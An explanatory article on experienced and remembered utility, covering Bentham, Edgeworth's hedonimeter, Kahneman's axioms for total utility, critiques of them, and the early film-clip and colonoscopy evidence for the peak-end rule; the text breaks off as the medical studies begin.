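# Experienced and Remembered Utility, and the Peak-End Rule

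## What "utility" means: felt, remembered and chosen

People can judge an experience while it is going on or after it has ended, and the two judgments often disagree. The peak-end rule, the best-known account of the later judgment, holds that a person's overall rating of a past experience is close to the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and that its length hardly matters. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several co-authors began the research behind the rule in the 1990s, first with short films, cold water and medical procedures. Their findings bear on how doctors might time a painful examination, how governments might measure well-being, and whether people choose what is good for them.

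The researchers describe all this with the word "utility", in a sense that most economists had given up decades earlier.

### From pleasure to choice

*An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, defined utility as the property by which a thing tends to produce pleasure or prevent pain. Bentham wrote that "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure" determine what people will do and set the standard for what they ought to do. In the fourth chapter he argued that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and that to judge an act one adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains. To support counting duration, he pointed out that everybody agrees an estate is worth more the longer its owner can keep it. He added that nobody considers the intensity of the pleasures the estate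 will bring. When people look back on a painful or pleasant episode, they do nearly the opposite, giving intensity a lot of weight and duration very little.

The founders of modern consumer theory in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, adopted this felt and measurable utility. Hands describes in *The Road to Rationalization* how their successors dropped it. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists replaced amounts of pleasure with rankings, which record that a consumer prefers one basket of goods to another but not by how much or with what feeling. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 with what became revealed preference theory, which starts from choices alone and requires only that they be consistent. Someone who picks A when B is on offer should pick B only when A is not. Samuelson hoped to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's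 lecture notes). Economists made each of these changes partly because they could observe purchases but not pleasure. Even so, Hands finds that they never agreed on exactly what the evidence was for any version of the theory.

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin gave separate names to two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is pleasure or pain as felt, which is what Bentham meant. They rejected economists' two standard arguments for ignoring experienced utility: that it can't be observed or measured, and that there is no need to measure it because rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever makes them feel good.

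### Two toasters

They countered the second reason with an example that the economist Paul Romer had suggested. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no reason to favour either toaster. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

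The man's gasp shows that he is in pain, but a gasp is not a choice, so a log of which toaster he used each day would not reveal the pain.

The case is invented, so it shows only that choice and feeling can separate in principle. An economist could also reply that the man is missing a fact and would switch toasters if somebody told him. That is fair, but it changes the standard from what he chooses to what he feels. The right-hand toaster is better for him because it spares him a shock, and his choices are a good guide only so far as he is well informed about his own feelings. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with healthy memories are often badly informed in this way. People learn from experience by remembering it, so if memory distorts an experience, the next choice will follow the memory. In one of their experiments, most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials,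 for reasons related to how it ended.

### The vocabulary

Most outcomes that people care about last longer than a moment, such as a medical procedure, or a safari in Kenya and the evenings of slides and stories that follow it. One therefore has to say whether "utility" refers to a moment, the whole experience or the memory of it. The right-hand column of the table uses the example of an imaginary dental patient who rates her pain from 0 to 10 every minute.

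| Term | Meaning | The patient, during and around four minutes of drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Instant utility | How good or bad a moment feels, as reported or recorded at that moment | Pain of 2, then 6, 6 and 3 |
| Utility profile | The curve of instant utility over the course of an episode | The four reports in order |
| Total utility | The value of an episode computed from its whole utility profile, in the simplest case the area under the curve | 2 + 6 + 6 + 3 = 17 units of pain times minutes |
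| Remembered utility | A person's overall rating of an episode after it has ended | "About a 5," she tells a friend that evening |
| Predicted utility | A belief about how an outcome will feel | "This will be an 8," she thinks in the waiting room |
| Decision utility | The weight an outcome has in a person's choices | What she would pay to avoid a second session |

Instant, total and remembered utility are all kinds of experienced utility. The patient reports her instant and remembered utility, but an analyst calculates total utility from her profile of instant utility, using rules about how moments ought to combine. Kahneman and colleagues derive those rules from a few axioms and call total utility a normative concept. It is the standard against which a rating given afterwards can be judged wrong.

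They also give instant and remembered utility different biological functions. Instant utility guides what the organism is doing now, with pleasure as a "go" signal and pain as a "stop" signal. Salt tastes better when the body is short of sodium, and food becomes less appealing, or even unpleasant, once the eater has had enough. Remembered utility guides whether the organism approaches or avoids a situation it has met before. Natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, and memory can do that well enough without accurately summing past pleasure and pain.

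Predicted utility can be wrong too. Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people eat the same ice cream or yogurt, or hear the same music, repeatedly for a week, and found that they were poor at predicting how their liking for it would change. People also overestimate how miserable paraplegics are. Kahneman and his co-authors suspect that people base this judgment on the accident rather than on the years of living with paraplegia.

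### How researchers measure each one

During a short laboratory episode, researchers can ask participants to report their feelings continuously. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation), while the viewers moved a sliding knob that controlled a row of coloured lights. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients undergoing a colonoscopy to rate their discomfort every 60 seconds, and for 53 patients an observer in the room made the estimates instead. In several of these studies, constant reporting had little or no effect on the overall ratings people gave later, which reduces the concern that it changes the experience.

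People can't use a knob to rate their feelings all day, so researchers study ordinary life with experience sampling, in which they prompt people at random times of day to report how they feel at that moment. In the studies that *The Role of Affect Spin* describes, researchers prompted participants four to nine times a day for several consecutive days. This is still a small sample. The methods paper *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* explains that researchers who use this method assume the sampled moments represent the rest reasonably well.

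The method is also demanding for participants, which makes it impractical for large populations. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe an easier substitute, the day reconstruction method. Participants first divide the previous day into episodes, as in a short diary. They then note when each episode began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom, and how strongly they felt each of several emotions from 0 to 6. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), which introduced the method, reports a trial with 909 employed women whose results closely matched established findings from experience sampling. In Kahneman and Riis's summary, which gives the sample as 1,018 working women in Texas, average enjoyment was 4.68 when the women socialised with friends, 2.97 when they commuted alone and 2.15 when they were dealing with the boss and doing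 nothing else.

These are memories, although fresh and specific ones, and the evidence on how well they stand in for real-time reports is mixed. A study by Dockray and colleagues, summarised in *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect*, collected both kinds of report from 94 working women. The correlations between them ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 after correction for measurement error. But *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis of how people feel on and off the job, found different results with the two methods. In real-time studies, positive feeling was about the same at work as outside it, or slightly higher (a standardised difference of 0.09, which could be chance). In day reconstruction studies, it was clearly lower at work, by 0.33. This contrast appears only when the analysis excludes one outlying study, so it is only suggestive. A possible explanation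 is that people who look back on a working day may partly report what they think of work.

The obvious way to measure remembered utility is to ask people. Fredrickson and Kahneman asked viewers, "Overall, how much pleasure did you experience during the film?" but worried that they might take this to mean their most extreme feeling. In a second study they therefore told viewers that they were compiling a videotape for future participants, and asked them to rank the unpleasant clips so as to keep the overall unpleasantness as low as possible. Redelmeier and Kahneman had their patients rank the colonoscopy against other unpleasant experiences, such as stubbing a toe or an average visit to the dentist.

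Researchers infer decision utility from people's choices. The colonoscopy patients said whether they would rather have another colonoscopy or a barium enema, and participants in other experiments made a real choice about which of two episodes to repeat. Kahneman and colleagues add that researchers can also infer remembered utility from whether people approach or avoid something they have met before. But if a repeat choice were the only measure of remembered utility, "people choose by remembered utility" would be true by definition. The claim can be tested only where researchers have a separate rating to compare with the choice, as they did in the film and colonoscopy studies.

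### Can anyone measure a feeling?

Kahneman and colleagues' first argument that feelings can be measured is that people's reports of them follow regular patterns. Psychologists have long measured loudness and felt temperature, which are just as private as pain. The reported intensity of a sensation, *S*, often follows a power function of the physical magnitude of the stimulus, *I*, roughly *S* = *kI*ⁿ, where the exponent *n* differs from one sense to another. The functions are similar across people, and those for the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks are as regular as the rest.

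They also argue that feelings have a zero, because pleasure and pain, like hot and cold, are two different qualities joined at a neutral point. If someone puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one pail warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral varies with circumstances, but the neutral feeling stays the same, so it can serve as a common mark for comparing one person's feelings at different times and, with more caution, the feelings of different people.

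Orderly curves are good evidence that the reports track something real, but two people whose reports follow the same curve may still differ in what they feel, so your 6 and my 6 may not be equally bad. The neutral point helps show whether a feeling is good or bad, but does little to show how strong it is. The least demanding version of Kahneman and colleagues' theory requires only that people can order moments from worse to better and recognise the neutral one. This is much easier to believe than that their reports measure pain the way a thermometer measures temperature.

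A harder doubt is whether there is one scale at all. Kahneman and Riis concede that it may be too much to ask people to place a headache, a pang of guilt, beautiful music and the hope of a better future on a single scale, let alone to combine several of them when they come at once. Their best answer is that animals and people constantly choose between approaching and avoiding, and must somehow weigh unlike things against each other to settle such conflicts. This suggests asking people whether they are impatient for their present situation to end or would like it to go on. The question works for boredom and deep absorption as well as for pain, although the answer also depends on what the person expects to happen next. Kahneman and Riis would not rely on any single question, and *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* notes that well-being surveys generally ask about more feelings than pleasure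 and pain.

Experienced utility is also hard to measure in practice. Broekharst, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation*, compared four approaches for deciding which treatments are worth their cost. Bodily signs such as heart rate capture only the moment, and their units are hard to convert into one another. Ratings of the peak and the end require the experience to end, but many illnesses end only in death. Reaction-time tests of approach and avoidance make little sense for things that nobody can avoid, like accidents. Ratings of the whole experience afterwards are influenced by other people's opinions and the patient's own rationalising, yet Broekharst and colleagues judged these the most promising of the four for their purpose. Kahneman and Riis instead treat reports of current feeling as more authoritative than later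 ratings.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin limited their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. They thought that such cases certainly exist, but they did not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are all that matters.

### Two selves, one person

Kahneman later attributed the two kinds of judgment to an "experiencing self" and a "remembering self", terms that are still used. In one talk (transcript in Kahneman, 2015), he illustrates them with a doctor's questions. The experiencing self answers "Does it hurt now when I touch you here?" The remembering self, which keeps score and maintains the story of a life, answers "How have you been feeling lately?"

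Kahneman and Riis start from the common estimate that a psychological moment lasts up to three seconds. That makes some 20,000 moments in a waking day and more than 500 million in a life of seventy years, nearly all of which are forgotten. To illustrate what memory keeps, they describe a music lover who listens with delight to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disk makes a shocking sound. In their view, the scratch ruins only the memory and not, as people say, the whole experience, because the listener had already had half an hour of pleasure.

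The experiencing self and the remembering self are only labels for the same person answering two sorts of question. Remembering is also an experience. If the music lover winces a week later at the thought of the scratch, that moment has its own instant utility, as do the moments spent watching slide shows after the safari. Kahneman had been inclined in earlier work to dismiss the remembering self as a faulty instrument, but he and Riis wrote that evaluations matter because people act on them and care deeply about the story of their lives.

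Separating these notions turns some apparent truisms into claims that could be false, chiefly the claim that people maximise utility. If utility is whatever people's choices reveal, anyone who chooses consistently maximises it, but if it is pleasure and pain as felt, the claim has to be tested. Kahneman and colleagues expected it to be roughly right in many situations and badly wrong in others. To tell these situations apart, researchers need to know how moments add up to a total, which moments of an episode determine how people rate it afterwards, and how far that rating differs from the total. They also need to know whether people follow the total or the rating when deciding to repeat an experience. Even with those answers, when a patient's reports during a procedure conflict with the same patient's verdict a month later, the doctor still has to decide which to act on.

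## Adding up the moments: total utility and objective happiness

In 1881, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed measuring happiness by the area under a curve of pleasure felt over time. In the 1990s, Kahneman and his co-authors worked out the conditions under which this area measures happiness correctly.

### Edgeworth's machine

Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined a perfect instrument, the "hedonimeter", that continually registers how much pleasure a person feels. Its pointer rises and falls with the person's feelings and leaves a trace on a surface moving at a constant speed. The area between the trace and the zero line over any period is the quantity of happiness the person had during that period.

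Edgeworth chose the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as the unit for the area's height, and counted all such increases as equal. He argued that if someone preferred one of these increases to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure, and so would be at least two noticeable steps. He didn't regard this as a proof. He compared it to the rule in probability of treating cases as equally likely when we see no difference between them, which people act on but find hard to justify.

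Edgeworth also worried about the width of the curve. Thoughts and feelings may run faster at some times than at others, so an hour on the clock could contain more experience in one state than in another. He thought that dreams were fast but faint. A complete record would then need a third dimension, the speed of feeling. Edgeworth decided that this probably mattered little in practice, because people can combine speed and intensity into a single rating. For a whole society, he added up the curves of all sentient beings over all future time, which gives the quantity that utilitarians want to maximise.

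Nobody has built the machine, but Kahneman and Riis suggested a candidate in 2005. The psychologist Richard Davidson and his team had found that the difference in electrical activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain tracks the balance of positive and negative feelings. A portable device for measuring this difference did not yet exist.

### Objective happiness

*Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) applied Edgeworth's idea to longer stretches of life. Given a dense record of a person's instant utility over time, Kahneman valued each episode by the area under the curve and defined the person's "objective happiness" over a period as the curve's average height. The measure is objective only in that an observer calculates it by a fixed rule, without asking the person to look back. The record still consists of the person's own reports, and the measure leaves out the person's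 circumstances, as the philosopher Anna Alexandrova notes in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (2005).

As a first approximation, Kahneman would call a woman named Helen objectively happy in March if she spent most of the month doing things she would rather have continued than stopped, little of it in situations she wanted to escape, and not too much of it in a neutral state. To apply this definition, an observer only needs to sort her time into good, bad and neutral, perhaps with a few grades of intensity.

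The total and the average can rank periods differently when the periods differ in length. Eight hours at +3 have a total of 24 and an average of 3. If two more hours at +1 follow, the total rises to 26 but the average falls to 2.6, although the extra hours were pleasant. The average therefore violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pleasant moments cannot make an episode worse. It still works for periods of equal length, such as Helen's March and her neighbour's, but comparing a short operation with a long one requires the total.

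Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explored whether economists could appraise public projects by measuring experienced utility instead of preferences. They argued that people mispredict their own feelings, which distorts the preferences they state.

### The axioms

In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues asked which assumptions would make the area under a utility profile the correct measure of total utility. In their notation, a utility profile *f* gives the instant utility *f*(*t*) at each time *t* of an episode, with 0 for a moment that feels neither good nor bad. The profile *f* & *g* is *f* followed directly by *g*. *f* ≽ *g* means that *f* has at least as much total utility as *g*, and *f* ~ *g* means that they have the same total utility.

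| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral stretches | Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged | *f* & *n* ~ *f*, where *n*(*t*) = 0 throughout |
| 2. Raising a moment | Making a moment feel better never lowers the total | If *f*(*t*) ≥ *g*(*t*) at every *t*, then *f* ≽ *g* |
| 3. Separate periods | If one period is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after | If *f* ≽ *g*, then *f* & *h* ≽ *g* & *h* and *h* & *f* ≽ *h* & *g* |
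| 4. Equal increases | Raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time leaves their ranking unchanged | If *f* ≽ *g*, then *f* + *c* ≽ *g* + *c*, with *c* added over equally long stretches |

Theorem 1 concerns the first three axioms. Given some technical conditions, such as continuity, they hold if and only if there is a function *v*, never decreasing and with *v*(0) = 0, such that total utility ranks profiles by

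*U*(*f*) = ∫ *v*(*f*(*t*)) d*t*.

The function *v* converts each moment's rating into a value, and total utility is the sum of these values over time. This function is fixed except for its unit, just as a length can be given in feet or metres.

The proof divides a long period into equal slots, each with a constant level of instant utility. Because separate periods don't affect each other's ranking, an older result by the economist W. M. Gorman implies that total utility must rank profiles by a sum with one term per slot, *V*₁(*x*₁) + *V*₂(*x*₂) + … By the axiom on neutral stretches, a slot at level *x* surrounded only by neutral time is equally good wherever it falls, so every slot must have the same function. Dividing that function by the length of a slot gives *v*. As the slots get narrower, the sum becomes the integral.

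Theorem 2 assumes that the ratings form a cardinal scale, meaning that the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 6 to 7. The axioms on neutral stretches, raising a moment and equal increases hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by the plain integral, ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*. If the ranking never depends on which of two moments gets an extra point, a point must be worth the same at every level, so *v* is a straight line.

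The choice between the two theorems can change which of two episodes is worse. The imaginary dental patient reported pain of 2, 6, 6 and 3 over four minutes, a total of 17. A second session with a steady pain of 4.5 would total 18, making it slightly worse. But suppose the badness of pain grows with the square of the rating. The first session then scores 4 + 36 + 36 + 9 = 85 and the second 4 × 20.25 = 81, so the steady session is better. To settle on a function, somebody has to judge how much time at one level is equivalent to a given time at another. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, considers an observer who finds one minute at −5 as bad as two minutes at −3. On this judgment, *v*(−5) is twice *v*(−3).

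It follows that the order of moments makes no difference to total utility, which depends only on how much time a person spends at each level of instant utility. The dental session would have the same total if the patient's pain had run 6, 6, 3, 2. Temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a painful minute to an episode cannot improve its total, also follows, and it needs only the axioms on neutral stretches and raising a moment. Adding a neutral minute leaves the total unchanged, and making that minute painful cannot improve it. Most participants in the cold-water experiment violated this principle when they chose to repeat the longer trial.

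The economist Loren Fryxell later also derived an integral, but from people's preferences over experiences that unfold in time. In *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* (2019), the total equals the integral of how intense the preference is at each instant. This approach may appeal more to economists who distrust reports of feelings.

### An hour's queue for a three-minute ride

Suppose a visitor to a theme park queues for 60 minutes at −1, mildly bored, and then enjoys a three-minute ride at +5. The plain integral is (3 × 5) − (60 × 1) = −45, and the average over the 63 minutes is about −0.7. Fifteen minutes of queuing would have offset the ride.

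Kahneman and colleagues give a general test for episodes that mix pleasure and pain: the total is positive only if the ratio of the pleasure's intensity to the pain's is greater than the ratio of the pain's duration to the pleasure's. The queue lasts 20 times as long as the ride, so the pleasure of a minute on the ride would have to be more than 20 times as intense as the displeasure of a minute in the queue. On a plain scale it is 5 times as intense. With the squared values from the dental example it is 25 times as intense, which makes the total 75 − 60 = +15 and the outing worthwhile. The sign of the total therefore depends on *v*, and ratings that only rank moments cannot determine it.

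People who judge an outing by intensity alone will compare a 5 with a 1 and call it a success, however long the queue was. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction do something similar, remembering the brief, intense pleasures and giving little weight to how long the milder suffering lasted.

### One scale and one zero

The axioms assume that a single number can describe each moment. Kahneman's evidence was that the brain seems to constantly evaluate the current state as good or bad. He acknowledged that separate systems appear to handle good and bad, and that both can be active at once, but he still thought a single value was useful. Mitrouchev doubts that a single value always makes sense, and asks what number would describe somebody who is eating chocolate while sad. In *Experienced Utility and Objective Happiness* (2000), Kahneman treated it as an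 empirical question whether people can compare physical with emotional pain, and likened the task to comparing the loudness of sounds that differ in pitch. This is a fair defense of comparing moments, but it gives less support to adding them up, which also requires the differences between values to be meaningful.

An error in the zero point has a larger effect on the total the longer an episode lasts. Suppose the bored visitor writes −1 for a state that is really neutral, and the whole scale is off by one point. The correct figures are then 3 minutes at +6 and 60 minutes at 0, and the total changes from −45 to +18. Because a one-point error shifts the total by one unit for every minute, it most distorts comparisons between long and short episodes, which is where the theory departs furthest from people's own judgments. If the total is a plain integral, the error doesn't affect comparisons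 between equally long episodes.

Mitrouchev doubts that the zero point is as constant as Kahneman and colleagues suppose, because people adapt. Someone who has become rich enough for caviar may rate tuna lower than before. If the tuna now gives less pleasure, the lower rating is correct, as the theory requires. But the rating is misleading if the tuna tastes as good as ever and the person has merely raised their standards for rating it. Kahneman called this second possibility a "satisfaction treadmill" and suspected that it explains some of the apparent evidence that people adapt to changes in their lives. Ratings alone are not enough to tell which has happened. Neither is likely to matter much over a 20-minute examination, but both could over decades, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that one scale is unlikely to work for the same person as a baby and as an adult.

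### Does one moment's value depend on another's?

Mitrouchev gives the example of John, who plays a football match and drinks a beer. If he plays first, he rates the match 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and, because he is running on a full stomach, the match −3, for a total of 2. So order seems to matter after all.

Kahneman and colleagues anticipated this kind of case, noting that whether a strenuous walk or a book is the better way to spend an afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Their axiom on separate periods applies to feelings, not events, and they assume that each moment's rating already includes any effect of what came before or what the person expects next. John's −3 therefore already reflects his full stomach. Once he has given his ratings, 6 and then 7 add up to the same total as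 7 and then 6, and Mitrouchev's example doesn't contradict that.

Kahneman supported the point with a thought experiment. A man wins $500 and then $10,000, and dies suddenly. This is better for him than winning the prizes in the opposite order, because $500 is a disappointment after $10,000. But if we know only that he had two pleasant experiences before he died, one much stronger than the other, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev finds the role of the death unclear and would accept the axiom only for episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other. The death presumably excludes the pleasure of remembering the prizes, which would otherwise be part of the total. Requiring a gap between episodes seems unnecessary if the ratings capture everything, and would remove only some of the error if they don't.

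The defence works, but it makes the theory depend heavily on the ratings. In *Back to Kahneman* (2024), the behavioural scientist Daniel Read asks whether the colonoscopy patients who rated their pain also felt fear, hope or curiosity, and whether one number captured all these feelings. Similarly, people who rate their happiness at a party may report how much they are enjoying the party and leave out their worry about a medical test.

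The theory also gives an hour at a given level the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists usually allow people to count later outcomes for less. Kahneman and colleagues reply that this makes sense for someone making a choice today, who cares more about the near future, but total utility is not assessed from any particular point in time. Mitrouchev answers that a man may care more about his evenings with his cat than about his mornings at work. If he enjoys the evenings more, however, their ratings are already higher. To justify an extra weight, he would need a reason to count equal feelings unequally. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and thought him irrational because the day of the week is no reason for indifference. Mitrouchev is not sure that people always need a reason to weight some moments more than others.

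### Cutting an episode out of a life

Even with a perfect curve, an analyst has to decide where an episode begins and ends. Read describes a party that starts to give pleasure when the invitation arrives, gives more while it lasts, and gives a little more whenever the guest remembers it. In his view, its effect on later feelings never quite reaches zero. To say that one party was better than another, an analyst has to assume that the episode could be inserted into any life without changing the rest of it, a condition Read calls personal independence. He could not think of an episode that meets it. Colonoscopies don't, since a patient with a bad memory of one may avoid the next.

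Extending the period captures more of these effects, but some always fall outside it unless it covers the whole life. Read therefore concludes that few outcomes, possibly none, satisfy the conditions under which Kahneman and colleagues wanted to apply their measure. In the theme park example, if the visitor's memories of the ride add up to 45 minutes at +1 over the following years, the outing's total utility is zero instead of negative.

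This seems too pessimistic for many practical comparisons. A doctor choosing between two ways of doing the same examination only needs to know how their effects on the patient's life differ, and some after-effects will be much the same either way. But when the two methods leave different memories, the after-effects differ as well, and the doctor has to estimate them in addition to the integral over the 20 minutes in the examination room.

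### Is the total happiness?

The philosopher Fred Feldman takes Kahneman to mean that people are happy to the extent that they want their present experience to continue. According to Zimmerman's review of Feldman's 2010 book, *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?*, Feldman offers two counterexamples. Some people thrive on change and would be unhappy if even an enjoyable experience continued. Others want an experience to continue out of curiosity, although they are not enjoying it.

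These cases count against one definition of instant utility more than against the measurements. Alexandrova observes that researchers have usually asked people how strong their feelings are, not whether they want to go on, and the answers can differ. Someone may find the high from a drug pleasant and still want it to stop. Feldman also accepts adding up happiness. In his account, people's happiness at a moment is the sum of how pleased and displeased they are about the things they have in mind, and their happiness over a period is the integral or the average of those sums. Zimmerman, who largely agrees with him, is not sure that happiness can be added up even in principle, because adding requires a scale on which one amount can be twice another.

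Alexandrova's objection would apply even to a perfect hedonimeter. She imagines being elated when a rival fails and later feeling ashamed of it. On reflection she decides that she was not really happy then, although she doesn't deny the pleasure. Kahneman could answer that her shame is itself unpleasant and lowers her average when it comes, but she replies that her judgment is about the earlier time. In another case, borrowed from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman discovers that her seemingly devoted partner was using her all along, and has to decide whether to go on calling those years happy. Alexandrova thinks the woman could reasonably answer either way. If researchers justify asking people about their well-being by saying that each person is the best judge of it, they cannot then reject a revised answer.

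Alexandrova argues that Kahneman's objective happiness was more than a measure of mood, because in 1999 he wanted governments to raise objective well-being rather than satisfaction. By 2000 he was more cautious, and described objective happiness as one significant constituent of a good life. Alexandrova grants that the elation in her cases happened, so the integral can still measure felt pleasure and pain, but her cases count against calling it happiness without qualification. Feldman's additive account has a similar problem. Zimmerman imagines Joe, who is pleased about something and equally displeased with himself for being pleased. The sum is zero, but Zimmerman is inclined to think Joe is unhappy.

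Alexandrova concludes that whether the integral is the right measure depends on the setting, and that choosing it is partly a moral decision. How a patient feels may be all that matters during a painful medical procedure, but in a court, fairness matters more than the mood of the people involved. For decisions such as whether disabled people need more social workers, she suggests that researchers show people the record of their own feelings and let them revise it.

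## The peak-end rule and the first evidence for it

Total utility counts every moment of an episode. The ratings that people give afterwards look more like an average of a few moments, and the peak-end rule names two:

remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2

The peak is the most intense instant utility, pleasant or unpleasant, during the episode, and the end is the instant utility as the episode closes. Researchers usually measure the end by averaging the last few reports, such as those from the final ten seconds of a film clip or the final three minutes of a medical procedure. The imaginary dental patient, who reported pain of 2, 6, 6 and 3, has a peak of 6 and an end of 3. The formula gives 4.5, close to the "about a 5" she told her friend. It would still give 4.5 if her pain had stayed at 6 for forty minutes instead of two.

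### Adding or averaging

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compared two ways in which people might arrive at an overall judgment. One is to add. If someone has a course of painful daily injections, the difference between having nine and having seven seems to be the pain of the eighth and ninth, and anyone who accepts this has accepted that suffering is a sum. The other is to take a weighted average. Each moment's utility *x* gets a weight *w*, and the judgment is

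*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = 1.

The weights always add up to 1, so a longer episode has more moments but the same total weight. The plain mean gives every moment equal weight, while the peak-end rule gives half the weight to the peak and half to the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman compared the peak-end rule to a remark in Milan Kundera's novel *Immortality*, that "memory does not make films, it makes photographs".

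The peak-end rule emerged from data on how people judge others' discomfort. In 1992 Carol Varey and Kahneman showed participants series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by someone standing in an awkward position or listening to loud drilling. The episodes lasted from 15 to 35 minutes, and participants judged how bad each one was overall. Fredrickson and Kahneman report a later reanalysis in which the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variance in these judgments, and adding duration accounted for another 3%.

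Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. The third series in the table is invented for comparison.

| Series | Sum | Plain mean | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-5-8-6 (invented) | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

People who added up the discomfort would have judged 2-5-8-4 worse, by 19 to 15. The peak-end average correctly ranks it as better, but so does the plain mean, by a smaller margin. The result is therefore strong evidence against adding but only weak evidence for the peak-end rule in particular. To make the two averages disagree, the extra moment has to be worse than the mean so far but better than the last moment. The invented series meets this condition, so it is better than 2-5-8 by the peak-end rule and worse by the plain mean. A third explanation for the original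 result is that people dislike episodes that keep getting worse, as 2-5-8 does.

The participants in this experiment read numbers, without feeling pain or having to remember it, so the 94% reflects how people condense a list. Some of the pattern can therefore arise without any failure of memory.

### The film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman then studied people's own feelings. They chose plotless clips whose images changed little, and kept those during which pilot viewers' ratings varied little. Twelve of the 16 clips came in two versions, a long one of 64 to 125 seconds and a short one that was roughly the first third of the long one. Each of the 32 participants, at the University of California, Berkeley, saw six of the twelve in the short version and six in the long, and gave every clip an overall rating by marking a 100-millimetre line.

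For each viewer, the researchers correlated these overall ratings with features of the knob readings, separately for the six pleasant and the six unpleasant clips. They then averaged the correlations across viewers. Calculating the correlations within each viewer kept the results from being distorted by some people using the scale more generously than others.

| Correlation of the overall rating with | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
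|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end combined | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, with peak and end held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Kahneman and colleagues, summarising the study in 1997, give 0.77 instead of 0.78 for the combined measure with pleasant clips.

The long versions of the unpleasant clips got worse ratings than the short ones, an average of 65 against 55. But viewers also felt worse as these clips went on, and once the researchers held the peak and the end constant, duration explained no further difference in the ratings. Lengthening the pleasant clips made no reliable difference. A puppy playing with a flower scored 30 in the long version and 34 in the short one. Viewers seem to have tired of it, since the average knob reading had dipped just below neutral by the end of the long version. Waves breaking on a beach scored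 45 in the long version and 51 in the short one, although the average reading never went below neutral. If the ratings were a sum of pleasant moments, the long version could not have scored lower. Only 16 people saw each version, so either difference could be chance. Viewers did notice that the clips differed in length, but on average they estimated that the long ones lasted twice as long as the short ones, when the true figure was about three times.

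The evidence for the end is much weaker than the evidence for the peak. With unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted ratings better than the peak and end combined, and the end had almost no relation to the ratings once the peak was held constant (0.04). With pleasant clips, the end predicted ratings independently of the peak. The difference arises because the unpleasant clips got steadily harder to watch, so the last moment was usually close to the worst one, and the peak and end correlated at 0.91.

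Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the mean of the knob readings for each clip but left it out because it "offered no new information". They had chosen clips that were steady, so the peak, the end and the mean must have been close together. A rule based on the mean would probably have fitted about as well as the peak-end rule.

The near-zero figures for duration also need some care, because holding the peak constant can remove some of the effect of duration itself. A longer clip has more chances to produce an extreme reading, just as thirty throws of a die will usually include a higher number than three throws. Fredrickson and Kahneman warned readers about this and put more trust in the overall pattern, in which duration affected the feelings of the moment more than the ratings given afterwards. If people added up their feelings, duration should affect the later ratings more.

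In the second study, 96 participants ranked the clips at the end of the session without having used the knob. The correlation between duration and the ranking of the unpleasant clips was 0.24 for those who knew beforehand that they would rank them, and 0.12 for those who did not. In both groups the long unpleasant clips ranked slightly but reliably worse, although Kahneman and colleagues later wrote that duration had no effect on the rankings.

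### Colonoscopy and lithotripsy

Film clips last a minute or two and are only mildly unpleasant, so the next step was to study real pain. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible viewing tube through the large bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses such as kidney stones. The patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure and rated the total amount of pain within an hour afterward.

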